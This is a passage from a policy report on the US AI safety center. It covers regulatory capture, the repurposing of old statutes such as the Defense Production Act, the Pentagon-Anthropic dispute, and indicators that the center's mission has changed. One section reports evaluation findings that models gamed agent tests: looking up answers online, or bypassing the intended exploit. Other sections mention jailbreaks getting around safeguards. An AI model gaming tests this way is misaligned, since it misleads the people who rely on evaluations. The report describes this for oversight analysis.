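| What came just before? | A damaging finding | A change of policy | Executive Order 14409 |
| Which findings disappeared? | Those about American companies | Those that officials thought sensitive | Some about American models, and Chinese censorship results |
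| How did developers react? | They welcomed the halt or kept quiet | They might object | OpenAI defended the center |

The last row is weaker than it looks, since OpenAI may have defended the center partly because it preferred a civilian tester to the NSA. Hindustan Times cited analysts who thought companies might worry that national-security officials would delay their releases. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom thezvi quotes, gave a more principled reason for the same preference, arguing that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency would keep the process from turning into a licensing system.

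The White House removed Collin Burns from the center after four days, reportedly because he had been a researcher at Anthropic. His removal also points to political direction, since he would probably have lasted longer if Anthropic had captured the center.

But the two kinds of influence can work together if developers persuade the White House, which then gives orders to the center. Transformer reported that the president was listening to several business leaders during the dispute over Mythos and Fable, and the critics in the Associated Press story feared that officials would mute the center's findings in deference to the industry. In that case, the developers would have captured the White House's AI policy rather than the center. A legal right of access to the models would do little to help, because the center still wouldn't be free to publish what it found.

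To add this second source of pressure to the model, suppose there is also an even chance that officials will punish the center for publishing, at a loss of 6. This raises the expected loss by 3. With the tolerant developer, the total goes from 8 to 11, and a center that would have published now stays silent. Neither pressure would have been enough on its own, so an outsider who saw only the silence and blamed just the company or just the officials would be only partly right.

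A subtler possibility is that officials come to share an industry's outlook because they know and respect the people who work there. The law professor James Kwak, writing in Carpenter and Moss's book, calls this cultural capture. The center recruits from a small group of experts, many of whom have worked for developers. FedScoop reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wants such people to join for "tours of duty". Someone on a short tour may hope to return to the industry afterwards. But a former employee knows where a company's tests are weak, and an evaluator with a good reputation may find work elsewhere after offending one developer.

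Capture would be easier to establish with drafts of a report from before and after the developer read it, along with the developer's comments. If the evaluators removed a correct and important finding because the developer threatened to withhold its next model, the deletion would directly support the third premise. It would not be evidence of capture by the developer if they removed the finding because publishing it would have helped attackers, or because the White House objected.

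## Using the Defense Production Act and other old statutes for AI oversight

A legal right to information would make the US center less dependent on developers' goodwill. Congress hasn't given it one, but officials can sometimes find such a right in an existing law. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on their largest models and the results of their safety tests. Congress had passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, to keep the armed forces supplied.

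Biden gave the Act a new goal without changing its text, so this was conversion, but it created oversight where there had been none. In a better-known example from American environmental law, the Supreme Court held in 2007 that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, whose main provisions date from 1970, when legislators worried mostly about smog and soot. The Environmental Protection Agency then used that law to limit greenhouse gas emissions from cars.

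### The Act's powers and its expiry dates

Three parts of the Defense Production Act remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Under Title I, the president can require a company to accept a government contract and fill it before its other orders, if he considers this necessary or appropriate for national defence. Title III allows loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including the one Biden used.

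Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president require reports from "any person", inspect records and take sworn testimony when he needs the information to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department has used it to survey industries such as shipbuilding and semiconductors. Companies have to answer, and a wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The government must generally keep confidential business information secret.

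Presidents have interpreted "national defense" broadly. Biden used the Defense Production Act to support clean energy, and in October 2026 President Trump declared oil production and refining essential to defence, according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. Treating advanced AI as a defence matter required a less expansive interpretation than either of these.

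Congress has typically renewed the Act for short periods. In 1953 it let four of the original seven titles expire, including the powers to requisition property and set prices, and it has renewed the Act at least 53 times since 1950, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Act lapsed for about ten months in 1990 and 1991, and again in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026 and, in December, to 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding bill moved the date to 11 December, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026).

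The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), an earlier edition of the report, lists a few provisions that don't expire, but section 705 isn't among them. The survey power was therefore still in force in early December 2026 but would expire within days unless Congress acted. A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 and limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August.

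### What Biden's order required

Executive Order 14110 required developers to report their plans for training "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. They also had to report how they protected the models from theft, who possessed the model weights (the numbers that training produces), and how the models performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour.

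Until the Commerce Department set a more precise definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies also had to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. At a more realistic 40 per cent, it would take about 29 days. Probably no model had passed the main threshold when Biden signed the order, so the duty mainly concerned the next generation of models.

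The Commerce Department ran a pilot survey in 2024. That October, the White House announced that companies had told the department about their red-team results, plans to train powerful models and large computing clusters. The answers don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't judge how detailed they were or whether any official acted on them.

In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Companies above the thresholds would have had to describe their current activities and their plans for the next six months. The department estimated that no more than 15 companies would be covered. The rule would have added the requirement to the department's existing regulations on industrial surveys, making it harder to remove than a paragraph in an executive order.

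The Commerce Department hadn't finalised the reporting rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. He ended the instruction to collect the reports, but the power to survey companies came from the Defense Production Act. A new Commerce Secretary who wanted the same information could have sent out another survey. The center's voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued after the compulsory reports ended.

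### Does the survey power cover safety tests?

Supporters of Biden's reading can point first to the text of Section 705, which applies to any person and explicitly covers studies of industry's ability to support defence. Developers are also now defence suppliers. In July 2025 four AI companies signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the Defense Department, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). A military that relies on a model needs to know whether a hostile state could steal it or trick it into misbehaving, and red-team tests can help to answer that question.

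Opponents can reply that the government may collect information only to administer the Act, which is about production. A test of whether someone could use a chatbot to make a pathogen measures a danger to the public, not the capacity of an industry. Quarterly reports with no end date also look more like ongoing supervision than a study. On this view, Biden was using a survey to do the work of a regulator that Congress had never created.

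The Supreme Court strengthened the opponents' case in June 2024, between the order and the proposed rule, when it overturned *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under that doctrine, courts had for 40 years usually accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. Two years earlier, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Court had required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could claim a power of great economic and political significance. That decision limited the use of the Clean Air Act, the same repurposed law the Court had helped to extend in 2007.

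Neither ruling settles the matter. The Court accepted in *Loper Bright* that Congress can expressly give officials discretion, and section 705 lets the president collect what is necessary or appropriate "in his discretion". That discretion clearly covers which records to request, but a judge would probably decide independently whether a safety report has anything to do with administering the Act. *West Virginia* seems less of an obstacle, because sending a questionnaire to 15 companies is a much smaller step than reorganising the country's power stations.

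Biden's reading of the Defense Production Act therefore looks fairly defensible for questions about computing clusters, training plans and protection against theft, but weaker for tests of harm to the public. No court appears to have ruled on it.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Two years after Biden's order, the Defense Department reportedly considered using the same Act to reduce AI safeguards. Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to reach an agreement, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

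According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the day before the deadline but offered to help the department move to another supplier. He said in a statement that the department had threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards, and to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Amodei called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other treated the company as a danger to it.

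The Pentagon doesn't seem to have carried out its threat to use the Act. An order would have relied on Title I rather than the survey power, and it might have failed. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude, though the Pentagon could have answered that it wanted the same model under a different contract.

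Hegseth carried out the other threat, announcing the designation on 27 February. Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department relied on two laws that let it exclude risky suppliers, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts.

A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the first designation in March and struck it down on 27 August. She also found that the department had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights to free speech and due process. The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the second designation 2–1 on 25 September. Anthropic had challenged that ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

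The courts considered the same events under different definitions. The first law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person". Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals judges used this difference to distinguish the California ruling without rejecting it. This is good evidence that a few words can decide whether officials can repurpose a law, although the courts also disagreed about the constitutional claims.

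The appeals court resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because of national security, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). It also accepted Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency as evidence of risk. The department had skipped procedures that the law required before an exclusion, but the judges considered this error harmless. If other courts follow this approach, *Loper Bright* may restrain officials less under security laws than under other laws. This ruling can't establish that by itself, because the judges were divided and it is still being challenged.

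National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) points out that the ruling may turn a tool for excluding hostile suppliers into one used against American companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs. If a developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, the Pentagon could thus treat those refusals as a defect.

### The legal basis for the June suspension

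The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on 12 June, three days after their release, and lifted them on 30 June. In its July report on Executive Order 14409, the Congressional Research Service mentioned that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to an advanced model, but it didn't name the legal basis. Its October report on Anthropic identifies the measure as these export controls.

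Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions behind the controls. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other is a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invoked both in an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. As Lawfare explained, the department can issue such a letter with immediate effect and without public comment.

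The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. It didn't directly order a shutdown, but Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everybody. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

The department had previously advised that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown cites three of these opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and notes that a bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access. The bill would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power. An essay in the Harvard Law Review also found that the regulation concerns military intelligence in a few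 countries, while the letter covered foreign nationals in general.

Lawfare was more sympathetic, calling the likely legal framework "at least facially plausible" before the legal basis became public. It contrasted this with the "legally dubious" supply-chain designation. The appeals court later upheld half of that designation, so lawyers' predictions about such unusual uses of the law deserve some caution.

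Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). A bipartisan group of House members asked whether other companies should expect the same treatment (Duncan, 2026, *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration’s Anthropic restrictions*). A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

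Of the five uses compared in the table, the first created a duty to report on safety, and the others concerned access to a product or the terms of its supply.

| Law | Original purpose | Use for AI | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Information about defence production | Reports on training and safety tests, from 2023 | Duty ended in January 2025 |
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Priority for defence contracts | Reported threat to make Anthropic remove safeguards, February 2026 | Apparently not carried out |
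| Title 10, section 3252 | Keeping adversaries out of military systems | Designation of Anthropic, 2026 | Struck down in August |
| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | Excluding risky suppliers | Designation of Anthropic, 2026 | Upheld in September; under challenge |
| Export Control Reform Act | Controlling exports of sensitive technology | Licence for foreign use of two models, June 2026 | Lifted after 18 days |

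### The symmetry argument

These cases suggest an argument against using old laws at all. If a president reads a vague law broadly to demand safety reports, a successor who cares nothing for safety might use the same reading to demand supplies or obedience. People who would object to those demands should therefore oppose using the law for safety reports too.

The argument applies well to the survey power itself. A later president could send developers a section 705 questionnaire about which military requests their models refuse and which employees wrote the refusal policies. Those questions would fit a law on defence production at least as well as questions about pathogens. Officials could use the answers to choose a company to punish.

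It explains the events of 2026 less well. Biden used section 705, whereas a priority order would have relied on Title I, and a court could read one broadly and the other narrowly. The designations and the June letter rested on other laws. Officials also did not seem to need a precedent from Biden. In January 2025 his administration issued a rule extending export controls to model weights, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce it. In June 2026 the department that had issued the rule claimed power over the use of the models. Anthropic would probably have been no safer if Biden had never used the Defense Production Act.

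Biden may still have made governing AI through security law seem more normal. This effect is hard to measure, but it would be visible if government lawyers started citing his order to defend a later one.

A mistaken licence requirement can also do more harm than a mistaken request for information. The request takes up some staff time and perhaps exposes a company's secrets, but the licence requirement can cut off every customer overnight, as happened in June. The symmetry argument is therefore a much better reason to avoid stretching powers to command companies than powers to request information from them.

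### Speed when Congress doesn't act

People who use old laws can argue that the alternative is often no oversight at all. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports, and Lutnick restricted Fable 5 three days after its release. By contrast, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Union's powers over general-purpose models did not become enforceable until August 2026, more than five years later. If a newly released model could help criminals break into hospital computer systems, a law that took effect five years later would come too late to protect those hospitals.

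However, officials who act this fast may act on poor information. According to public reports that Mayer Brown cites, the June letter followed a warning from an American company that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. A trusted public evaluator could help settle this kind of disagreement. The center is in the same department as the export-control bureau, but officials had told it to stop publishing assessments only days earlier.

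Quick decisions can also turn into unplanned policy. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, argues that each enforcement decision becomes a precedent, and that these can accumulate until they work like a rule. Formal rulemaking is slower, but it lets affected companies and the public comment before the rule applies.

### What makes a repurposed power last

Whether an old statute can be used for AI oversight depends first on its wording. In the supply-chain cases, the term "any person" covered an American company with no hostile intent, but "adversary" did not. A power also lasts longer if the underlying law doesn't expire. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act has had four expiry dates since September 2025, and even a well-drafted reporting rule based on it would have lost its legal basis each time Congress failed to renew the Act.

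How long a converted power lasts also depends on its legal form. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, and a secretary can withdraw a letter just as quickly. To repeal a final regulation, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, consider comments and defend its reasons in court. If the Commerce Department had finished its reporting rule in 2024, Trump could still have removed it, but probably not on his first day. Officials who want a converted power to survive should therefore start the rulemaking early, while the order is still in force.

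A favourable court ruling also helps, though it can't stop an agency from giving up a power it no longer wants to use. The Supreme Court's 2007 decision gave climate regulation a legal foundation that survived Trump's first term, but in 2025 his second administration moved to withdraw the scientific finding that the car rules depended on.

Finally, a power needs supporters who rely on it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission grew strong because civil rights groups used its work and defended it. The reports under Biden's order were confidential, so nobody outside government could use them and few people had a practical reason to fight for them. An unclassified annual summary, with the companies' secrets removed, might have given researchers, insurers and legislators a reason to defend the reporting.

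The controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 ended after 18 days, but lifting them did not require the Commerce Department to give up its legal claim that remote use of a model can be an export. Unless a court or Congress rejects that claim, a future secretary can send the same letter to another developer.

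## Indicators that a body's mission has been converted

Officials can change an AI safety body's goals without changing its rules, so they may leave no document for lawyers to examine. By contrast, when the Commerce Department stretched export-control law to cover two AI models in June 2026, it sent a letter whose legal basis lawyers could examine.

In *From Metaphors to Measures* (2014), Philip Rocco and Chloe Thurston called for observable indicators of gradual institutional change. Words such as "drift" and "layering" are metaphors, so two scholars can apply different ones to the same institution.

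The definitions of the four mechanisms suggest what evidence to look for. Displacement leaves a repealed text and its replacement. To show layering, a researcher has to count how many cases still reach the old body after a new one opens beside it. Showing drift requires one set of figures showing that the rules or budget stayed the same and another showing that their effect changed. Evidence of conversion has to come from what the staff do, for whom, and with what results.

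A body's name is a poor substitute for this evidence, as the UK institute and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre both show.

### Eight things to measure

Each indicator in the table compares a body with itself at an earlier date.

| Indicator | Data source | Measure | Warning sign | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission wording | Task lists and contracts | Tasks added, dropped or reworded | The aim of reducing danger disappears, or promotion of industry appears | The whole government changed its vocabulary |
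| Spending by task | Internal budgets and timesheets | Share of money and staff hours per task | Testing for danger loses a quarter of its share under a steady budget | One large purchase distorted the year |
| Staff expertise | Staff lists, job advertisements, authors of reports | Share of staff who can test models for danger | Trade or policy specialists replace evaluators | Companies pay evaluators more |
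| Reporting line | Organisation charts and emails | Who assigns work and approves reports | An office with a stake in the results approves them | Agencies need to coordinate in an emergency |
| Choice of models tested | Full log of tests | Share of tests by developer's country and type of danger | Leading domestic models drop out | Foreign models are free to download |
| Share of results published | Log of tests and public reports | Reports published per test completed | The share falls for domestic models only | The findings would help attackers |
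| Unfavourable findings about domestic firms | Public reports, developers' documents, drafts | Serious flaws disclosed per domestic model tested | Flaws known to staff never become public | The developer is still fixing them |
| Effect on decisions | Decision records and developers' accounts | Share of major decisions that used the findings | Officials use only findings that help domestic industry | Other evidence mattered more |

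The one-quarter threshold for spending is arbitrary. Choosing a threshold before seeing the data matters more than the exact figure, because every budget changes a little from year to year.

Spending and staffing are the most informative indicators because they are hard to fake. A minister can quickly rewrite a body's mission statement without changing anything else, but moving half its evaluators to trade policy would show in payroll records for years.

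Observers can often check the innocent explanation too. If evaluators are leaving for better pay, the body should still be advertising to replace them. If it is advertising for trade lawyers instead, pay is probably not the main reason.

Outsiders have no figures on the US center's spending by task, and the nearest substitute is its list of news items. NIST listed 11 items between September 2025 and early June 2026. Two announced assessments of named models, and most of the rest were about test methods, standards or partnerships. This suggests that the center did much more than compare American models with Chinese ones, but counting items gives an announcement written in a day the same weight as an assessment that took months.

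### The center's public assessments

The list below contains the public assessments of named models that the center released between late 2024 and November 2026, as far as they can be traced. It leaves out American models included only for comparison.

| Published | Model | Developer | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with the UK institute) | Anthropic | US |
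| 18 December 2024 | o1 (with the UK institute) | OpenAI | US |
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | China |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | China |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China |
| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | China |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3, cyber capabilities only (with the UK institute) | Moonshot AI | China |
| August 2026 or later | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China |

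Both reports before June 2025 were on American models, and all six since then have been on Chinese ones. The GLM-5.3 entry comes only from the center's news list and may not be a full assessment, but the other five are also on Chinese models.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a random ordering of the eight reports would put the two American ones first only one time in 28.

NIST's news list from June 2026 omits the Kimi K2 Thinking assessment, one of the three published in the year after the renaming, so the list is not a complete record.

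CAISI presented its September 2025 evaluation as a response to the AI Action Plan's instruction to publish assessments of Chinese models, so this pattern could have arisen without staff favouring American companies. But the instruction came from the center's political superiors, and a new goal set from above is what conversion would look like. The center also has a practical reason to assess these models, because it can test them without their developers' consent.

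### What the unpublished tests do to the figures

The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and NIST's wording suggests that it did them under its agreements with developers. All the developers known to have such agreements are American.

By then the center had published two reports on American models and three on Chinese ones. If all 40 tests were of American models, they would have made up 93 per cent of the 43 tests, and the center would have published at most 5 per cent of its American work.

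NIST didn't say how many of the evaluations took place after the renaming. If half did, American models would account for 20 of the 23 tests since June 2025, or 87 per cent, but none of the published reports. Even four unpublished tests would make American models the majority.

These figures are rough because NIST may have counted several tests of one model separately, and the center may have tested Chinese models without publishing the results. But the public list is clearly poor evidence of which models the center tests, and much better evidence of which results the government wants people to see.

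### Unfavourable findings about American models

The 2024 reports set a demanding baseline. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported that publicly available jailbreaks got around the model's safeguards in most cases. The institutes, then still using their original names, published this unwelcome result about a company's product under their governments' names four weeks after the product's release. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* was less critical. It reported that o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 hacking challenges, against 35 per cent for the best comparison model, but had no section on safeguards.

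The center doesn't seem to have published a similar report on an American model since June 2025, but it has published some criticism. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a December 2025 post on CAISI's research blog, Hamin and Edelman searched the center's records for cases where a model passed a test without solving the task. They found that GPT-5 had looked up the answers to hacking challenges online. OpenAI's older GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular software flaw, but flooded the server with random data instead. Anthropic's Opus 4 also bypassed the intended flaw in some tasks.

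These findings were mildly embarrassing for the companies, though the post was mainly about designing better tests. The UK institute later drew a blunter conclusion from similar research. According to CyberScoop, it wrote, "Every model we have tested for this behavior attempted to cheat". The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

A count of the center's own reports also leaves out findings that its partners publish. CyberScoop reported in 2025 that OpenAI credited the center with insights about two previously unknown vulnerabilities. FedScoop reported that models generally answered about half the questions on Scale AI's chemistry benchmark correctly, and that the best answered about two-thirds correctly.

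The center's treatment of foreign competitors is also useful evidence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said its 2025 DeepSeek report showed that "American AI dominates". The report found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. MeriTalk pointed out that the four American models did not include xAI's Grok, which others had found to produce misinformation and hateful language. The choice of comparison models can therefore make an industry look better than it is, even if every measurement is correct.

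Later reports included results that Lutnick would have found less convenient. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick tests afterward to favor American models. NIST reported that GLM-5.2 seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models. An office meant only to promote American AI would probably have left these findings out.

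### A converted mission or a secret one?

A body's mission has been converted when its results are used for a different purpose, whether or not it publishes them. If a body stops publishing but its evaluators still look for the same dangers and developers still fix the flaws those evaluators find, its work has become secret but its mission has changed little.

The UK institute kept some results secret from the start, withholding its biology findings from both 2024 joint reports at a time when nobody doubted its commitment to safety. Experts from the NSA and CISA also helped the center test o1's hacking abilities early on, so security agencies' involvement in 2026 is weak evidence of a new mission.

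Testing appears to have continued after publication halted in June 2026. Two people familiar with the center told Transformer in July that it was testing advanced models as before. In August Semafor reported that observers expected the White House's new framework to mirror evaluations already under way. Neither report describes the tests in enough detail to show whether their purpose had changed.

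Secrecy can lead to conversion. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice argued in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that required secrecy, to the detriment of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. If he is right, officials may stop asking for tests of dangers that matter mainly to the public.

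The log of tests could help settle the question. Suppose it showed that in the year after the halt the center tested 20 American models and reported serious flaws to the developers of ten. The center would then seem to have continued its old mission in secret. If it had instead tested the same models only to rank them against Chinese competitors, conversion would be the better explanation.

### Scoring the center at four dates

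The next table scores each indicator for change since late 2024. A score of 0 means no reported change, 1 means a partial or disputed change, and 2 means a clear change. A question mark means there is too little public evidence for a score. The scores are original to this report, and someone else could reasonably change several of them by a point.

| Indicator | Late 2024 | June 2025 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
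|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission wording | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spending by task | 0 | ? | ? | ? |
| Staff expertise | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| Reporting line | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Choice of models tested | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of results published | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Unfavourable findings about domestic firms | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect on decisions | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The wording scores 2 from June 2025 because the Commerce Department dropped the general commitment to safety and added the defence of American industry. The choice of models scores only 1 because the center added Chinese models but seems to have kept testing American ones.

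The reporting line scores 1 in May 2026 based on a later report that Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the center that spring. An outsider scoring the reporting line at the time would have given it 0. Staff expertise is unknown in November because the accounts of departures don't specify who left.

The center's effect on decisions is mixed. Lutnick used the DeepSeek report to argue that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", a commercial argument as well as a security one. The center had also agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI for federal procurement, which could give its results more influence. But Transformer reported that the center seemed to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June export controls took it offline, with little effect on the outcome.

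To combine the scores, multiply each by its weight, add the results, and divide by the highest possible total:

score = 100 × Σ(*w* × *s*) / (2 × Σ*w*)

Here *s* is an indicator's score and *w* is its weight. Each question mark counts as 0 in the low estimate and 2 in the high estimate. A total of one-third or less means the mission is mostly unchanged, a total above two-thirds means it is mostly converted, and anything in between means it is partly converted.

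| Weighting | Late 2024 | June 2025 | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight equal | 0 | 13–25 | 44–56 | 50–75 |
| Wording counts as much as the other seven together | 0 | 50–57 | 68–75 | 71–86 |
| Only spending, staff, models tested and unfavourable findings | 0 | 0–25 | 25–50 | 25–75 |
| All except share published and unfavourable findings | 0 | 17–33 | 42–58 | 42–75 |

In June 2025 the center rates as partly converted on the wording-heavy weighting and mostly unchanged on the other three. This explains much of the early disagreement about the renaming, since little except the wording had changed yet. A one-point change in the wording score would remove the difference. If the wording scores 1 instead of 2, because most of the technical tasks survived, the wording-heavy total falls to 25–32 and the center rates as mostly unchanged on all four weightings.

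By May 2026 the center's mission had been partly converted if all the indicators count equally, and mostly converted if wording counts most. If only the center's work counts, it is unclear whether the mission had changed much.

The last row helps separate secrecy from conversion, because it excludes the two indicators that depend most on publication. Its low estimate stays at 42 from May to November, and its high estimate rises from 58 to 75 only because we no longer know enough about the staff to score them. The halt therefore adds to the case for conversion only if publishing results was part of the mission.

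Anyone who chooses the weights after seeing the scores can reach almost any verdict about November. A total score can also hide a decisive fact. For example, if records showed that officials had deleted a correct warning about an American model to protect its developer, that would matter more than several unchanged indicators.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can fully track the mission wording because the center publishes its task list. They can also count public reports and check them for unfavourable findings. Job advertisements and the names on reports give a partial picture of the staff's expertise. Outsiders can't calculate what share of its results the center publishes, because they know roughly how many reports came out but not how many tests the center completed.

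The other evidence is in internal government records. The Commerce Department's inspector general can examine that department's records, including budgets, timesheets and successive drafts of a report. These would show spending, staffing and, for the most part, who approves findings. But the White House has no inspector general, so if the center reports to it informally, the records might reveal only the center's side of the exchange.

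The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can compare records from several agencies, so it is better able to find out whether the Treasury or the National Security Agency used the center's results. It may have trouble getting documents from the White House or intelligence agencies, though. Congressional committees can call witnesses and issue subpoenas, but the majority party usually controls them, and a president can claim executive privilege.

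Members of Congress could also ask more useful questions by requesting figures, which Senator Budd didn't do in his June 2026 letter about the halt. They could ask how many tests the center had completed in each quarter since 2024, broken down by the developer's country and the type of danger. They could also ask how many reports the staff had drafted, how many of those reports officials had cleared for release, and how many staff hours each task had taken. These figures would be of little use to an attacker, so officials would find it hard to withhold them on security grounds.

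## What a founding statute can and cannot protect

No law sets out the US center's tasks, so the Commerce Secretary was able to rewrite its mission in 2025, and officials were able to halt its reports in 2026, without breaking a statute. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted 29 to 0 for H.R. 9363, which would establish the center by law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Whether such a law would have prevented either event depends on its clauses, because different clauses guard against different kinds of change.

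### Which clause guards against which change

The table matches clauses to mechanisms and gives wording that legislators might have used for the imaginary food laboratory. The matching is original to this report.

| Clause | Guards against | Wording for the food laboratory | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and listed duties | Conversion | "The laboratory shall test packaged food for dangers to consumers" | Test one tin a year and spend the rest of the budget on export work |
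| Duty to publish | Quiet suppression of results | "It shall publish each result within 30 days" | Publish summaries too vague to use |
| Exclusive function | Layering | "No other office may approve packaged food" | Let a rival office issue "advice" that shops treat as approval |
| Authorised funding and periodic review | Drift | "Legislators shall review the budget and test list every three years" | Renew both unchanged |
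| Establishment in law | Displacement | "There shall be a food laboratory" | Keep it open with no staff |

A purpose clause limits the interpretations that a new director can defend. The laboratory's director could turn to exports because the law required only "good food". A list of duties sets a minimum but rarely a maximum, so a director can do a little of everything on the list and assign most of the staff to other work. To prevent this, legislators have to specify a quantity, such as a number of tests per year.

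In a statute, "shall" usually creates a duty and "may" gives a choice, but a duty matters little if nobody can enforce it. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court ruled that judges can compel an agency to act only if the law requires a discrete action. Publishing a specific report by a set date probably qualifies, but "measuring risks" probably doesn't. Anyone who sues must also show an injury, and in 1998 the Court accepted that voters were injured when they were denied information the law entitled them to. A duty to publish is therefore easier to enforce in court than a duty to test, unless the law exempts classified results.

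The most direct protection against layering is a statute that gives the laboratory an exclusive function, but then no other office can step in if the laboratory is slow or wrong. A milder clause would require other offices to obtain the laboratory's written opinion and to explain in writing if they reject it.

Authorised funding gives supporters a figure to cite in budget debates, though appropriators can provide less. A review date makes legislators look at the body again, but if the law also expires on that date, opponents can let it lapse just by delaying renewal.

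A founding statute does more to protect an institution's legal existence than to keep its staff in place. According to CNA, a reported plan would move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. A law that placed the center in NIST would not by itself prevent such a move.

### H.R. 9363, clause by clause

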